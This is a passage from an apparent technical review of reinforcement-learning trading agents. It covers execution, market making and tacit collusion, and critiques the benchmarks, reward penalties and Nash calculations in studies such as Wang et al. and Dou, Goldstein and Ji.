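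The paper's impact coefficients are presumably misprinted, so anyone repeating the experiment should recompute them. They are printed as 2.5 × 10⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁷, but the calculations beside them give 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With the printed values, selling a single share would lower the price by millions of dollars, and such a market could not have produced the reported results. A more serious problem is that Bao and Liu report no repeated training runs, so the paper doesn't show how often the relative reward ends in a one-day sale.

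### Low costs without a shared reward

Lillo and Macrì, who first circulated their study in 2024, kept the reward fixed and studied the outcome when independent learners are each rewarded only for reducing their own cost. Two agents each sold 100 shares over ten periods, starting from a price of 10. Each share an agent sold lowered the price it received in that period by 0.002, and each share either agent sold lowered the later price by 0.001. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates described earlier. Each agent observed the time, the current price and its own remaining shares, but received no information about the rival, including whether one existed.

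In this market, the joint optimum is for both agents to sell ten shares in every period, which costs each of them 11.0 on a position worth 1,000. Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three levels of volatility (the size of the random price changes) and tested each pair on 2,500 episodes.

| Volatility | Costs, averaged over each pair's test episodes | How the agents sold |
|---|---|---|
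| Almost none (10⁻⁹) | Mostly between the Nash level and the joint optimum for both agents, often close to the latter | On average, slightly more in the early periods |
| 0.001 | Below the Nash level for both agents in about half of the pairs; in the rest, one agent paid less and the other more | One agent usually sold faster and paid less |
| 0.01 | Below the Nash level for both agents in at least about half of the pairs, with wide variation between episodes | On average, more in the later periods |

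Volatility makes it harder for an agent to distinguish its rival's sales from random price changes. Suppose an agent sells 10 shares and the price falls by 0.03. If nothing else moved the price, total sales were 30 and the rival sold 20. With a volatility of 0.01, however, random changes are of the same order as this fall. Agents that Lillo and Macrì trained at one extreme of volatility and tested at the other still achieved low costs.

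In the first version of the study, Lillo and Macrì described the results at the lowest volatility as "strong evidence of tacit collusion". In the revised version, they call the outcomes supra-competitive but do not conclude that these are tacit collusion, because the experiments did not establish that the agents punish a rival that departs from the pattern. They still warn that the pattern could harm other traders, because the price takes longer to reflect what the sellers know.

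The training procedure might also explain these results. When an agent explored, it drew its sale at random around an equal division of its remaining shares, so exploration was centred on the joint optimum. Lillo and Macrì tested this by training ten pairs that explored around the Nash schedule instead. The average schedules again stayed close to equal sales, so biased exploration is an unlikely explanation.

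In another check, Lillo and Macrì's learning agent missed the best reply. They fixed one agent to what they took to be the Nash schedule and let the other learn, and it settled on the same schedule. They had expected this because a Nash strategy is a best reply to itself. But the schedule comes from a model in which each trader also pays for the temporary impact of the other's sales, whereas their agents paid only for their own. In their market, the best reply was to sell about 29 shares in the first period instead of 19, which would have lowered the learner's cost by about 4%.

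Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, point out that the two kinds of temporary impact require different Nash benchmarks. Under their formula for a market in which traders pay only their own temporary impact, the Nash cost is about 11.5. If both agents followed Lillo and Macrì's benchmark schedule in that market, each would pay about 11.2. Against the more suitable benchmark of 11.5, the agents' low costs look more cooperative. But the gap between 11.0 and 11.5 is only about 4%, roughly the size of the saving that the lone learner missed. Some pairs may have ended near the joint optimum simply because their agents failed to find profitable departures from it.

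### What memory adds

Koulouris and Campajola kept this design's number of shares, number of periods and impact coefficients, but changed several other features. Their agents sold simultaneously, so neither could react to the other within a period. The agents' exploration did not favour equal sales, and temporary impact depended on total sales. They then varied what the agents could know while selling, and trained ten pairs of each type of Q-learner.

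Agents that had to choose their entire schedule in advance settled near the Nash benchmark, as did most Q-learners that observed the time, the current price and their own remaining shares. An analysis of one training run suggested that the Q-learners' networks hardly used the price, which might explain this result. Koulouris and Campajola therefore redesigned the network to give the price more influence. The agents then used the price, but most pairs still ended up near the benchmark.

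When agents also received the earlier prices of the current episode and their own earlier sales, both agents in many pairs now paid less than the Nash benchmark. In most runs, such outcomes became more common as training went on. The agents sold more slowly than the benchmark schedule but faster than the joint optimum, and training for up to 60,000 episodes did not close the remaining gap.

In a market with almost no random price changes, an agent can work out its rival's total sales from the current price and its own remaining shares. With the history, it can also tell when the rival sold. It can then respond differently to a rival that has just sped up than to one that sold heavily at the start, which might allow it to reward patience. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that this kind of feedback sustains the lower costs.

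Their reward function complicates this explanation. In each period an agent received the cash from its sale, minus a constant, minus 0.002 times the square of its own sale. They say that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising implementation shortfall. But the sale price already includes temporary impact, so the last term deducts part of that impact a second time. The agents therefore had a reason to avoid large early sales even if they had learned nothing about cooperation.

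The size of this effect can be calculated. If both agents follow the same schedule in this market, each one's cost is 10 plus 0.003 times the sum of its squared sales. For traders who commit to a schedule in advance, the equilibria of the ten-period game are:

| Schedule both agents follow | Shares sold in the first period | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sales (joint optimum) | 10.0 | 13.00 |
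| Nash equilibrium for the reward with the extra penalty | 16.1 | 13.34 |
| Nash benchmark of Koulouris and Campajola | 18.9 | 13.66 |
| Nash equilibrium without the penalty | 22.4 | 14.13 |

The penalty puts the equilibrium of the agents' rewards about halfway between the published benchmark and the joint optimum. The agents with memory also ended up well inside this range, so they may have come closer to the selfish equilibrium of the reward they received, while the agents without memory stopped short of it. If so, memory helped the agents learn, but not necessarily cooperate.

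The benchmark also has an error in the opposite direction. Koulouris and Campajola took it from a formula for continuous trading and divided it into ten periods. With so few periods, the exact equilibrium without the penalty has faster early sales and a higher cost than their benchmark. Even the agents that seemed competitive paid less than this exact Nash cost.

The penalty may also explain another result in the same study. When each trader paid only its own temporary impact, the agents that chose schedules in advance settled on the slower schedule that belongs to a market with shared temporary impact, instead of the benchmark for their own market. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that agents with so little feedback could not learn the difference between the two markets. But if these agents also trained with the penalty, which the paper describes only for the later experiments, their reward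 would have favoured a schedule very close to the one they learned. Sales fall by about 14% from one period to the next in the equilibrium of the penalised reward, and by about 15% on the learned schedule.

The penalty probably does not explain everything. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), a later study of agents with memory, removed it, and both agents in all ten pairs still paid less than the Nash cost.

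## Market makers rewarded for profit, for market share or for a rival's losses

Unlike a fund with a block of shares to sell, a market maker has no fixed quantity to trade. Its reward affects how much it charges customers and how hard it competes with other dealers for orders.

### Spread, order flow and inventory

Dealers usually set their quotes relative to the mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices. The distance from the mid-price to a quote is the half-spread. If the mid-price is 100 and a dealer's half-spread is 2, the dealer buys at 98, sells at 102 and earns 2 per share relative to the mid-price. A half-spread of 1 earns half as much per share, so it is more profitable only if the dealer trades more than twice as many shares.

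Customers rarely buy and sell in equal amounts, so the dealer builds up an inventory. If it has bought 50 shares more than it has sold and the mid-price falls by 1, it loses 50. For this reason, most rewards for market makers have the form

reward = spread earned on new trades + inventory × change in mid-price − ζ × inventory²

Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, use a reward of this kind. They point out that without the last term, an inventory penalty, the rewards of a dealer who ends with no inventory add up to its cash profit. The penalty grows with the square of the position, so it is four times as large for 100 shares as for 50.

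If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, a dealer trained only on expected profit has no reason to avoid a large position. If its reward also penalizes large positions, it learns to skew its quotes. When it holds too many shares, it lowers both its bid and ask prices, so that customers buy more from it and sell less to it.

Risk can also make a dealer quote a wider spread, so a wide spread does not prove that competition is weak. In a simulation from *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), inventory costs and losses to better-informed customers accounted for about 40% of the spread in volatile periods but almost none in calm ones.

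### Three rewards in one market

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, compared dealers with different rewards and concluded that they competed without colluding. In their simulator, the mid-price moves at random and the dealers cannot influence it. Each dealer chooses one half-spread for buying and one for selling, between zero and an upper limit. A quote with half-spread d gets the weight e^(−αd), and each customer order goes to a dealer with a probability proportional to this weight. With two dealers,

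share of dealer 1 = e^(−αd₁) / (e^(−αd₁) + e^(−αd₂))

A higher α makes customers more sensitive to price. Only the relative weights matter, so nearly every order goes to a dealer even if all the quotes are wide. The dealers observe the price, the time and their own cash and inventory, but nothing about their rivals.

Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary, a program that controls volatility and the rate at which orders arrive but does not trade. Its reward was the negative of a simple rule-based dealer's risk-adjusted profit. They then trained a dealer, A, in the market the adversary controlled. Finally, they froze A's policy and separately trained three more dealers against it.

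| Dealer | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| A and the self-interested dealer | r = change in own profit − ζ × inventory² − an extra penalty for inventory left at the end |
| Rival-loss dealer | −r of dealer A |
| Hybrid dealer | ω × own r − (1 − ω) × r of dealer A − c × (ω − 0.5)² |

At every step, the hybrid dealer chooses its quotes and a number ω between 0 and 1. The term with coefficient c discourages extreme values of ω.

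The adversary does not seem to have made the market harder. On its own, dealer A earned 24% more in the adversary's market than in a fixed one, which Wang and colleagues interpret as robustness. But the number of steps without a trade fell from 27 to 17, which fits an order rate of nearly 500 instead of 400. The higher order rate alone would raise any dealer's profit by about 24%. More orders also mean more inventory, so the adversary may have been increasing the rule-based dealer's inventory penalty.

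### What the dealers earned

Wang and colleagues then paired the trained dealers in the fixed market, without further training. They report profit as running profit averaged over an episode, which is roughly half the final profit.

| Pairing | Average half-spreads | Shares of orders | Profits | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and self-interested | 2.49, 2.13 | 37%, 63% | 193, 275 | 4.62 |
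| A and rival-loss | 2.52, 1.48 | 16%, 84% | 81, 261 | 4.01 |
| Two self-interested | 2.12, 2.12 | 50%, 50% | 219, 223 | 4.24 |
| Self-interested and rival-loss | 2.17, 1.48 | 24%, 76% | 105, 234 | 3.65 |
| A and hybrid | 2.53, 2.10 | 33%, 67% | 172, 285 | 4.63 |
| Self-interested and hybrid | 2.15, 2.13 | 47%, 53% | 215, 219 | 4.28 |

The dealer rewarded for its rival's losses was not rewarded for its own profit, but against a self-interested dealer it earned more than a second self-interested dealer did. It also took most of the orders.

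Customers benefited from its presence. They pay the dealers' profits, which totaled 338 for this pair, compared with 442 for the self-interested pair. This 23% fall is larger than the 14% fall in the average spread because that average counts both dealers' quotes equally, while three quarters of the orders went to the cheaper dealer.

These profits leave out a cost related to the shares that dealers accumulate. The simulator splits the orders in each step evenly between buyers and sellers, but when the number of orders is odd, the extra one is always a customer's sale. The published figures fit episodes of 200 steps with an average of two orders per step. About half of the steps would then have an odd number of orders, so customers would sell about 98 more shares than they buy in each episode, leaving dealers with the difference. A position that grows steadily from 0 to 98 has a standard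 deviation of 28.3, the same figure Wang and colleagues report for a lone dealer.

The profit figures value this inventory at the mid-price, as if a dealer could sell it all without moving the price. When paired with the self-interested dealer, the rival-loss dealer probably held most of the extra shares, since its inventory varied more than five times as much. Its reward contains no penalty for its own inventory, so part of its apparent success comes from taking a risk that the profit figures do not reflect.

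### Did the dealers compete?

Wang and colleagues saw no evidence of collusion because the dealers' quotes and inventories mostly differed and the dealers rarely traded on the same side in the same step. They suggest that the dealers could not manipulate prices because the mid-price was outside their control. But dealers can overcharge customers without moving the mid-price by quoting wide spreads, and two different quotes can both be too wide. The two copies of the self-interested dealer often quoted nearly the same prices, but they had the same policy, so they would have done this whether or not they were colluding.

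A better test is to compare the quotes with the two benchmarks used throughout: the Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum. Leave inventory aside for now and suppose dealer 1 has share s₁ and half-spread d₁, so that it earns d₁ × s₁ for each order that reaches the market. If it raises d₁ slightly, it earns more on the share s₁ that it keeps, but its share falls at the rate α × s₁ × (1 − s₁). The two effects balance when

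d₁ = 1 / (α × (1 − s₁))

When two dealers quote the same prices, each gets half of the orders, so the Nash equilibrium half-spread is 2/α. With n dealers, it is n/((n − 1) × α).

The dealers earn the most together when both quote the upper limit, because customers trade at any price and the dealers' combined profit per order is the half-spread that customers pay. The lone-dealer tests confirm that a wider half-spread earns more. Dealer A filled nearly every order at a half-spread of 2.48 and earned 506, while the self-interested dealer filled about as many at 2.10 and earned 437.

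The same calculation gives an equilibrium half-spread of 2/(α × (1 − k)) when the reward is *own profit + k × rival's profit*. A dealer rewarded for its rival's losses does best to quote a half-spread of zero, since this takes as many orders as possible from its rival.

Wang and colleagues do not state α, but their results reveal it. According to the allocation rule, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two dealers' shares equals α times the gap between their half-spreads. When dealer A met the rival-loss dealer, the shares were 16% and 84% and the gap was 1.04, which gives an α of about 1.6. The four pairings with clearly different quotes put α between 1.4 and 1.6, and the equilibrium half-spread between about 1.2 and 1.4. For α = 1.5:

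| Reward of both dealers | Equilibrium half-spread | Half-spread that trained dealers quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (k = 1) | Upper limit | Not tested |
| Own profit (k = 0) | 1.33 | 2.12 (two self-interested dealers) |
| Own profit minus rival's (k = −1) | 0.67 | Not tested |
| Rival-loss | 0 | 1.48 (one rival-loss dealer) |

Customers of the two self-interested dealers paid a half-spread about 60% above the competitive benchmark. Even when the market included a dealer rewarded for a rival's losses, customers paid an average half-spread of 1.64, more than two own-profit dealers would have charged in equilibrium.

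The collusion index depends on the upper limit on the half-spread, which the paper does not state either. Dealer A's half-spread averaged 2.53 in one pairing, so the limit must be at least that high, and the index for the self-interested pair is at most about 0.66. If the limit were 5, the index would be 0.2. Calculating the index from profits instead of spreads would give the same result here, because combined profit is proportional to the half-spread.

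The inventory penalty could change the benchmark. A dealer who holds too many shares has a reason to quote a worse price to sellers and a better one to buyers. These adjustments largely cancel out in the average of the two half-spreads, but a quadratic penalty also widens both slightly. Only a strong penalty could account for the gap between 1.33 and 2.12.

### Why the spreads stayed wide

The training procedure offers a simpler explanation. Dealer A learned without a learning competitor, and in this market a lone dealer keeps its customers however much it charges. The self-interested dealer then trained against A's fixed policy. The most profitable response to A's half-spread of 2.49 is about 2.0, and the self-interested dealer learned to quote 2.13. In the final test it competed against a copy of itself, and neither copy could learn during the test.

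With more training, each dealer could have increased its profit by about 5% by cutting its half-spread to 1.78. If two dealers took turns learning the best reply to each other, starting from A's quote, their half-spreads would be 2.49, 2.02, 1.72, 1.54, 1.44 and so on towards 1.33, but the experiment stopped after the first reply.

The spreads were therefore above the competitive level, but there is no reason to call them tacit collusion. Dealer A never learned to punish a price cut, and the others had no opportunity to learn that a cut would lead to punishment.

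The missing response also explains why the rival-loss dealer did so well. A half-spread of 1.48 earns slightly more than matching an opponent that keeps quoting 2.17. But a self-interested dealer that trained against the rival-loss dealer would cut its own half-spread to about 1.41, raising its profit by about 30% and reducing the rival-loss dealer's by more than a third. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a rival-loss reward is a good way for an owner to make a profit.

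It is less clear why the rival-loss dealer stopped at 1.48 instead of quoting close to zero. Its reward rises when dealer A incurs a larger inventory penalty, so it may sometimes have gained by leaving A to buy unwanted shares. It may also have stopped learning too early. Wang and colleagues report how results varied between test episodes but not between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether another training run would have produced the same quote.

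### How the order rule changes the benchmark

*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) models a market in which the dealer with the best quote gets the whole order. As with sellers facing all-or-nothing demand, competition leaves dealers who are rewarded for their own profit with zero profit on average. Their spread is still positive, but it only covers their losses to the customer, who knows the asset's value when they do not. For common families of value distributions, the spread grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the asset's value. Spreads may therefore widen in a volatile market without any collusion.

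Oberle and colleagues keep Wang and colleagues' exponential weights but add background traders who always quote a half-spread of 1/α, giving customers an alternative if the learning dealers charge too much. With two dealers and α = 1.5, and ignoring inventory and order-size limits, the equilibrium half-spread falls from 1.33 to about 0.93. The joint optimum falls from the upper limit to about 1.23, because the dealers lose too many customers at wider spreads.

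Oberle and colleagues also compared a single learning dealer with an exact solution before studying several together. The dealer earned 94% to 96% of the best possible reward. In the experiments with several dealers, one received a private signal about the direction of the next price move. When the signal was more accurate, the informed dealer quoted a narrower spread, and its uninformed rivals either narrowed theirs too or barely changed them. Customers benefited in both cases, but the extra information changed how the dealers divided the profits.

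### The dealer that sets its own mix

The hybrid dealer's ω averaged 0.70, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a mostly self-interested stance that the dealer adapts to its opponent. But ω has no direct effect on the market and appears only in the reward. For given results, the reward is highest at

ω = 0.5 + (own r + r of dealer A) / (2c)

so ω rises above one half whenever the two dealers' combined reward is positive. How far it rises depends on c, which the designer chose. The average was 0.697 against dealer A and 0.695 against the self-interested dealer, so there is little sign that it adapted to its opponent.

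A fixed ω of 0.70 is equivalent to k = −0.43. With that weight, the best reply to dealer A would be a half-spread of about 1.75. The hybrid dealer quoted 2.10, almost the same as the self-interested dealer in the same position. Perhaps it had not learned to pursue the hostile part of its reward. In any case, a designer who wants a particular mix of goals should fix the weight instead of letting the agent choose whichever weight raises its reward.

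Wang and colleagues consider the hybrid more sustainable than the rival-loss dealer because it does less damage to its competitors' profits. Customers would prefer the rival-loss dealer because its presence led to narrower spreads, averaging 4.01 compared with 4.63 for the hybrid when dealer A was also in the market.

### Rewards for market share

The owner of a dealing business may want a larger market share as well as profit, for example to attract customers who will return later. In the two-dealer market above, a market-share reward works like a bonus b for every order won, so a dealer earns d + b per order. If both dealers receive the bonus, the equilibrium half-spread falls from 2/α to 2/α − b. With α = 1.5 and b = 0.5, it falls from 1.33 to 0.83.

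Neither dealer gains market share, because both have become more aggressive. They earn less actual profit, and customers save 0.5 per share. The bonus works like the sales bonus in Fershtman and Judd's model.

Researchers at J.P. Morgan developed a family of such rewards for simulated dealer markets. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) studied a single learning dealer under several reward formulations and against different competitors. Ardon, Vadori and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator*, then combined profit and market share in one formula:

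reward = w × scaled risk-adjusted profit − (1 − w) × change in distance from target share

Risk-adjusted profit is profit minus a multiple of the absolute gain or loss on inventory. A lucky gain is therefore penalised as much as a loss of the same size, and there is no penalty if the price doesn't move. The weight w sets the balance between the two goals. All dealers share one neural network, which receives w and the dealer's other characteristics as inputs, so it can learn a range of behaviour in a single training run.

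A dealer with a 20% target and a 30% share raises the second part of its reward by driving customers away. If several dealers had targets that added up to 100%, each would be rewarded for staying within its own part of the market, much like under an agreement to divide up customers. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, set the target at 100%, so a dealer always gains from a larger share. Over an episode, the changes add up to the dealer's average share, apart from a constant.

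The customers in these simulations also learn. Some want to trade a certain amount whatever it costs, while others trade only to make a profit. Ardon and colleagues kept w fixed and added as many as twelve profit-seeking customers to a market with three dealers and twelve customers of the first kind. The dealers then charged more, and the customers who had to trade paid for the dealers' losses to the profit-seeking ones.

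Vadori and colleagues varied the weight on profit in the reward of one of three dealers. With more weight on profit, that dealer quoted less attractive prices, lost market share and earned more. Profit-seeking customers left faster than those who had to trade. Skewing quotes and hedging, which here means selling inventory on an exchange, both cost money, so the dealer did less of each and held its inventory for longer.

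These results match the simple calculation, but they come from changing one dealer's reward while keeping the other two dealers' rewards the same. If all three put more weight on market share, their shares could not all rise, and most of the benefit would go to customers.

Ardon and colleagues found that dealers skewed their quotes less when they had access to more of the customers who must trade, whereas Vadori and colleagues found that they skewed more. Both results can be explained plausibly. The first could arise because a dealer with few such customers needs to offer better prices to get rid of its inventory, and the second because a dealer with many can count on a skewed quote to attract the trades it needs. A plausible explanation for a learned behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour would appear again in a slightly different simulation.

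Vadori and colleagues also measured how strongly agents' interests conflicted during training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Conflict between one profit-seeking dealer and one profit-seeking customer was about 0.6. When a second dealer joined, dealer-customer conflict fell to 0.2 and conflict between the two dealers reached 0.6. They conclude that competition between dealers benefits the customer. This is plausible, but the measure only describes how the agents' learning interacts and doesn't show what customers pay.

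A designer can also bring a dealer to a target market share without rewarding market share. In another experiment, Vadori and colleagues rewarded ten dealers only for risk-adjusted profit. A separate learning program adjusted the dealers' risk aversion and access to customers until one had about 25% of the market. Such a simulation can reproduce observed market shares, but it does not show that real dealers pursue market share as a goal.

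*Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2022) applied mixed rewards to the exchange itself. The exchange learned to set trading fees and payments to a market maker while the market maker was also learning. The exchange's reward combined its own profit with a measure of how equally profits were distributed among investors, and the designer could give more weight to market makers or to ordinary investors. The learned fees favoured whichever group had the higher weight.

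## How rewards for own profit alone lead to collusion-like outcomes

Wang and colleagues' dealers quoted wide spreads because their training stopped before they had responded to each other. More training does not always solve this. Traders that learn together for millions of rounds, each rewarded only for its own profit, often end up earning more than they would in the Nash equilibrium. Some learn to punish aggressive rivals, while others underestimate what aggressive trading would earn. In one model, both sides of the market profit from the same rise in price.

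### Sellers who learned high prices

Calvano and colleagues prompted most of this research with a 2020 study. Their Q-learning sellers faced the logit demand described at the start and remembered only the last round's prices. They chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the joint optimum. In round t, they explored with probability e^(−βt), which fell over time. A run ended once the sellers' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

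In the main example, two sellers reached the profit index of 0.85 mentioned earlier, which corresponds to a price of about 1.77 if both charge the same. At that price, per potential buyer, the sellers together earn about 0.19 more than in the Nash equilibrium, and buyers lose about 0.26. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to learned punishment, partly because of how the sellers reacted to a forced price cut. Researchers still dispute what that reaction proves. A later study of financial markets found that either punishment or mistakes can produce collusion-like outcomes, depending on how noisy the market is.

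### Two speculators who know the same secret

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates trade in assets that last for one period, such as options about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy more the further the price falls below the asset's average value. They could include pension funds that hedge a risk, or retail investors who trade on price charts. A market maker sees the total orders from speculators and noise traders and sets a price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

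In the main version, the insensitive investors take the other side of almost every order, so the price moves in proportion to the orders. Suppose the asset is worth 120 more than average and every unit bought raises the price by 1. If the speculators buy q₁ and q₂, each earns 120 − q₁ − q₂ per unit, which is the margin in the earlier Cournot example. The benchmarks are therefore the same too:

| | Each speculator buys | Price rises by | Remaining gap to true value | Profit of each |
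|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Collusion index of 0.75 | 35 | 70 | 50 | 1,750 |
| Joint optimum | 30 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 |

Each speculator uses Q-learning and is rewarded for its own trading profit. It observes the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. Its table has 46,500 cells, one for each combination of 3,100 possible states and 15 order sizes. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate 0.01. Each speculator makes about 20 million random trades during training, or roughly 430 per cell. Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run only when the strategies had not changed for a million periods. The runs lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

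### Restraint enforced by prices

When noise trading is light, the last price reveals how aggressively the speculators traded. In this setting, they scored about 0.75 on the collusion index and earned roughly 10% more than in the Nash equilibrium (middle row of the table).

To find out why, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained speculators. When it was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the speculators did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount in all three cases, and then largely returned to their earlier restraint. In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade aggressively for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost.

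In the most convincing test, the speculators could no longer observe the last price. The index fell to zero, so their restraint must have depended on remembering prices.

The speculators can learn this without reasoning about each other. As random exploration fades, both trade aggressively, prices move a lot, and both speculators gradually lower their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Eventually, cautious trading looks better to them in states where the last price moved only moderately. If both then trade cautiously, the next price also moves moderately, so they stay in those states. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still looks best, so it works as a punishment even though neither speculator intends one.

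The punishment is mild. To reproduce it in theory, Dou and colleagues assumed that speculators return to competition with a probability of 0.327 after a suspicious price, and continue for a second period with the same probability. In the table's middle row, a speculator's best deviation is to buy 42.5 units, which earns it 56 more in that period but lowers its expected later profit by about 61. The punishment is barely enough to deter this deviation, which fits Dou and colleagues' finding that the learned strategies are only approximately a Nash equilibrium.

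### Restraint by mistake

In a noisy market, the speculators still earned more than in the Nash equilibrium, but they did not react to an unexpected order or to a rival's forced deviation. On the table's scale, noise orders typically move the price by about 26, while a speculator that buys 42.5 instead of 35 moves it by only 7.5. A speculator can therefore infer little about its rival's order from the last price.

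Dou and colleagues attribute the restraint to a bias in how the speculators learn, in which bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose a small order always earns 50, while a large order earns 22 or 82 with equal probability, for an average of 52. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 starts with correct estimates and chooses the large order. If it earns 22, its estimate falls from 52 to 49, so it switches to the small order and corrects the estimate only if it happens to try the large order again. If it earns 82 instead, the estimate rises to 55, but the agent keeps choosing the large order, so later results bring the estimate back down.

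In the simulated market, a speculator has bad luck when noise traders trade in the same direction and worsen its price. A larger order loses more when this happens, so the speculators tend to abandon aggressive trading too soon. A single speculator would only hurt itself by making this mistake, but when both make it, the price moves less and both earn more.

The size of the errors supports this explanation. With a learning rate of 0.01, noise trading leaves a typical error of roughly 60 to 80 (on the table's scale) in an order's estimated profit, while the best deviation from the middle row earns only 56 more. The unknown value of the next asset adds an even larger error, but it affects large and small orders equally, so it does not favor small ones.

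Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". As noise increases, the collusion index first falls, because punishment stops working, and then rises again as the bias gets stronger.

Other learning mistakes can have the same effect. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers estimate demand from past data and then charge the price that looks most profitable. Their prices come to move together and, as a result, end up above the competitive level, even though the sellers experiment independently and never punish each other.

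The two firms in Miller and Pazgal's illustration have no costs, and each sells 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price. If a firm ignores its rival when it estimates demand, and the rival's price tends to rise by 0.5 whenever the firm's own rises by 1, the firm appears to lose only 0.75 units for each price increase of 1, instead of the true 1. If both firms make this error, their prices settle at 0.80 instead of the Nash price of 0.67. If the prices instead move one for one, both firms end up at 1, the joint optimum.

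### What happens in efficient markets

Dou and colleagues argue that when prices are efficient, the learning bias can support collusion but punishment cannot. A price is efficient here if it equals the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value, given the orders the market maker has seen. Prices are efficient in this sense in Kyle's 1985 model, on which they build.

In Kyle's model, the market maker reacts more strongly to each order when there is less noise trading, so the speculators trade smaller amounts to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, less noise trading does not make a rival's restraint easier to observe. With two competing speculators, the standard deviation of their combined orders is always about 1.4 times that of the noise orders. Dou and colleagues prove that price-based punishment fails in markets close to this case, however little noise trading there is.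 They also prove that a biased equilibrium exists, but this doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach it.

Their simulations do not settle the question, because the market they treat as efficient is very different from Kyle's. They lowered the parameter for the presence of insensitive investors from 500 to 5 and kept the market maker's weight on pricing errors at 0.1. In their pricing formula, the market maker's estimate of the asset's value then gets a weight of 0.1/(5² + 0.1), or 0.4%, so the price still depends almost entirely on the size of the orders.

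The effect of noise did change. A noise order moves the price 100 times as much with a parameter of 5 as with 500. The low-noise test in this market is therefore equivalent to one with 100 times as much noise in the original market, where speculators were already shifting from punishment to biased learning. This extra noise alone could have caused the lack of punishment.

### Who pays the speculators

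Dou and colleagues report the following profits and losses per period. The market maker roughly breaks even in both markets.

| | Each speculator | Insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Much noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each speculator would earn about 49, so the two earn about 10 more in total by colluding. The insensitive investors pay all of this extra profit, even in the noisy market. Noise traders lose 20 in that market because their own orders move the price against them, and they would lose the same amount if the speculators competed.

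More collusion also makes prices less informative and increases mispricing. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of noise orders. When the index is 0.75 and both speculators hold back equally, their model implies that informativeness is 23% lower than in the Nash equilibrium and that the average gap between the price and the true value is 25% larger.

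Liquidity also falls, by about 30% in the low-noise market, but this has practically no effect on traders there. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how much of an additional noise order ends up in the market maker's inventory. In the main version, that share rises only from about two ten-millionths to about three, and a noise order moves the price by almost exactly the same amount as before.

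### Is it collusion or ordinary trading?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", variants of which appear 322 times in their 44-page paper by his count. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, yet they deny that there is any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. The traders must earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a related argument from the pricing literature, that consumers are harmed by high prices, not by the strategies or learning algorithms behind them. This argument supports a behavioural definition, at least from the point of view of the investors who lose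 money.

The objection is stronger against the learning bias, which involves no threat. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology. By the definition used here, only the punishment route is tacit collusion.

Brown's title also suggests that the speculators are behaving normally. Ordinary caution explains most of the mispricing, but not the collusion index of 0.75. Informed traders hold back in any market because their own orders move the price against them. In the table, competing speculators already leave a gap of 40 between the price and the true value, and collusion widens it to 50. The index excludes this ordinary caution because it counts only the restraint beyond what each speculator would choose in the Nash equilibrium.

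In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang doubts that the experiments resemble real trading. Real firms may not train for so long, market conditions change, and there may be too little data. If the speculators traded once per second during normal US stock market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000 years.

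Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. This answers the objection about time, but the speculators in these experiments trained together, whereas separate firms would each have to simulate a rival whose learning program they do not know.

Other algorithms can learn much faster. Frick trained sellers that observed only market prices and their own profits, and these sellers could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods. That is a long time for a shop that changes its prices daily, but not for a program that changes them every few seconds.

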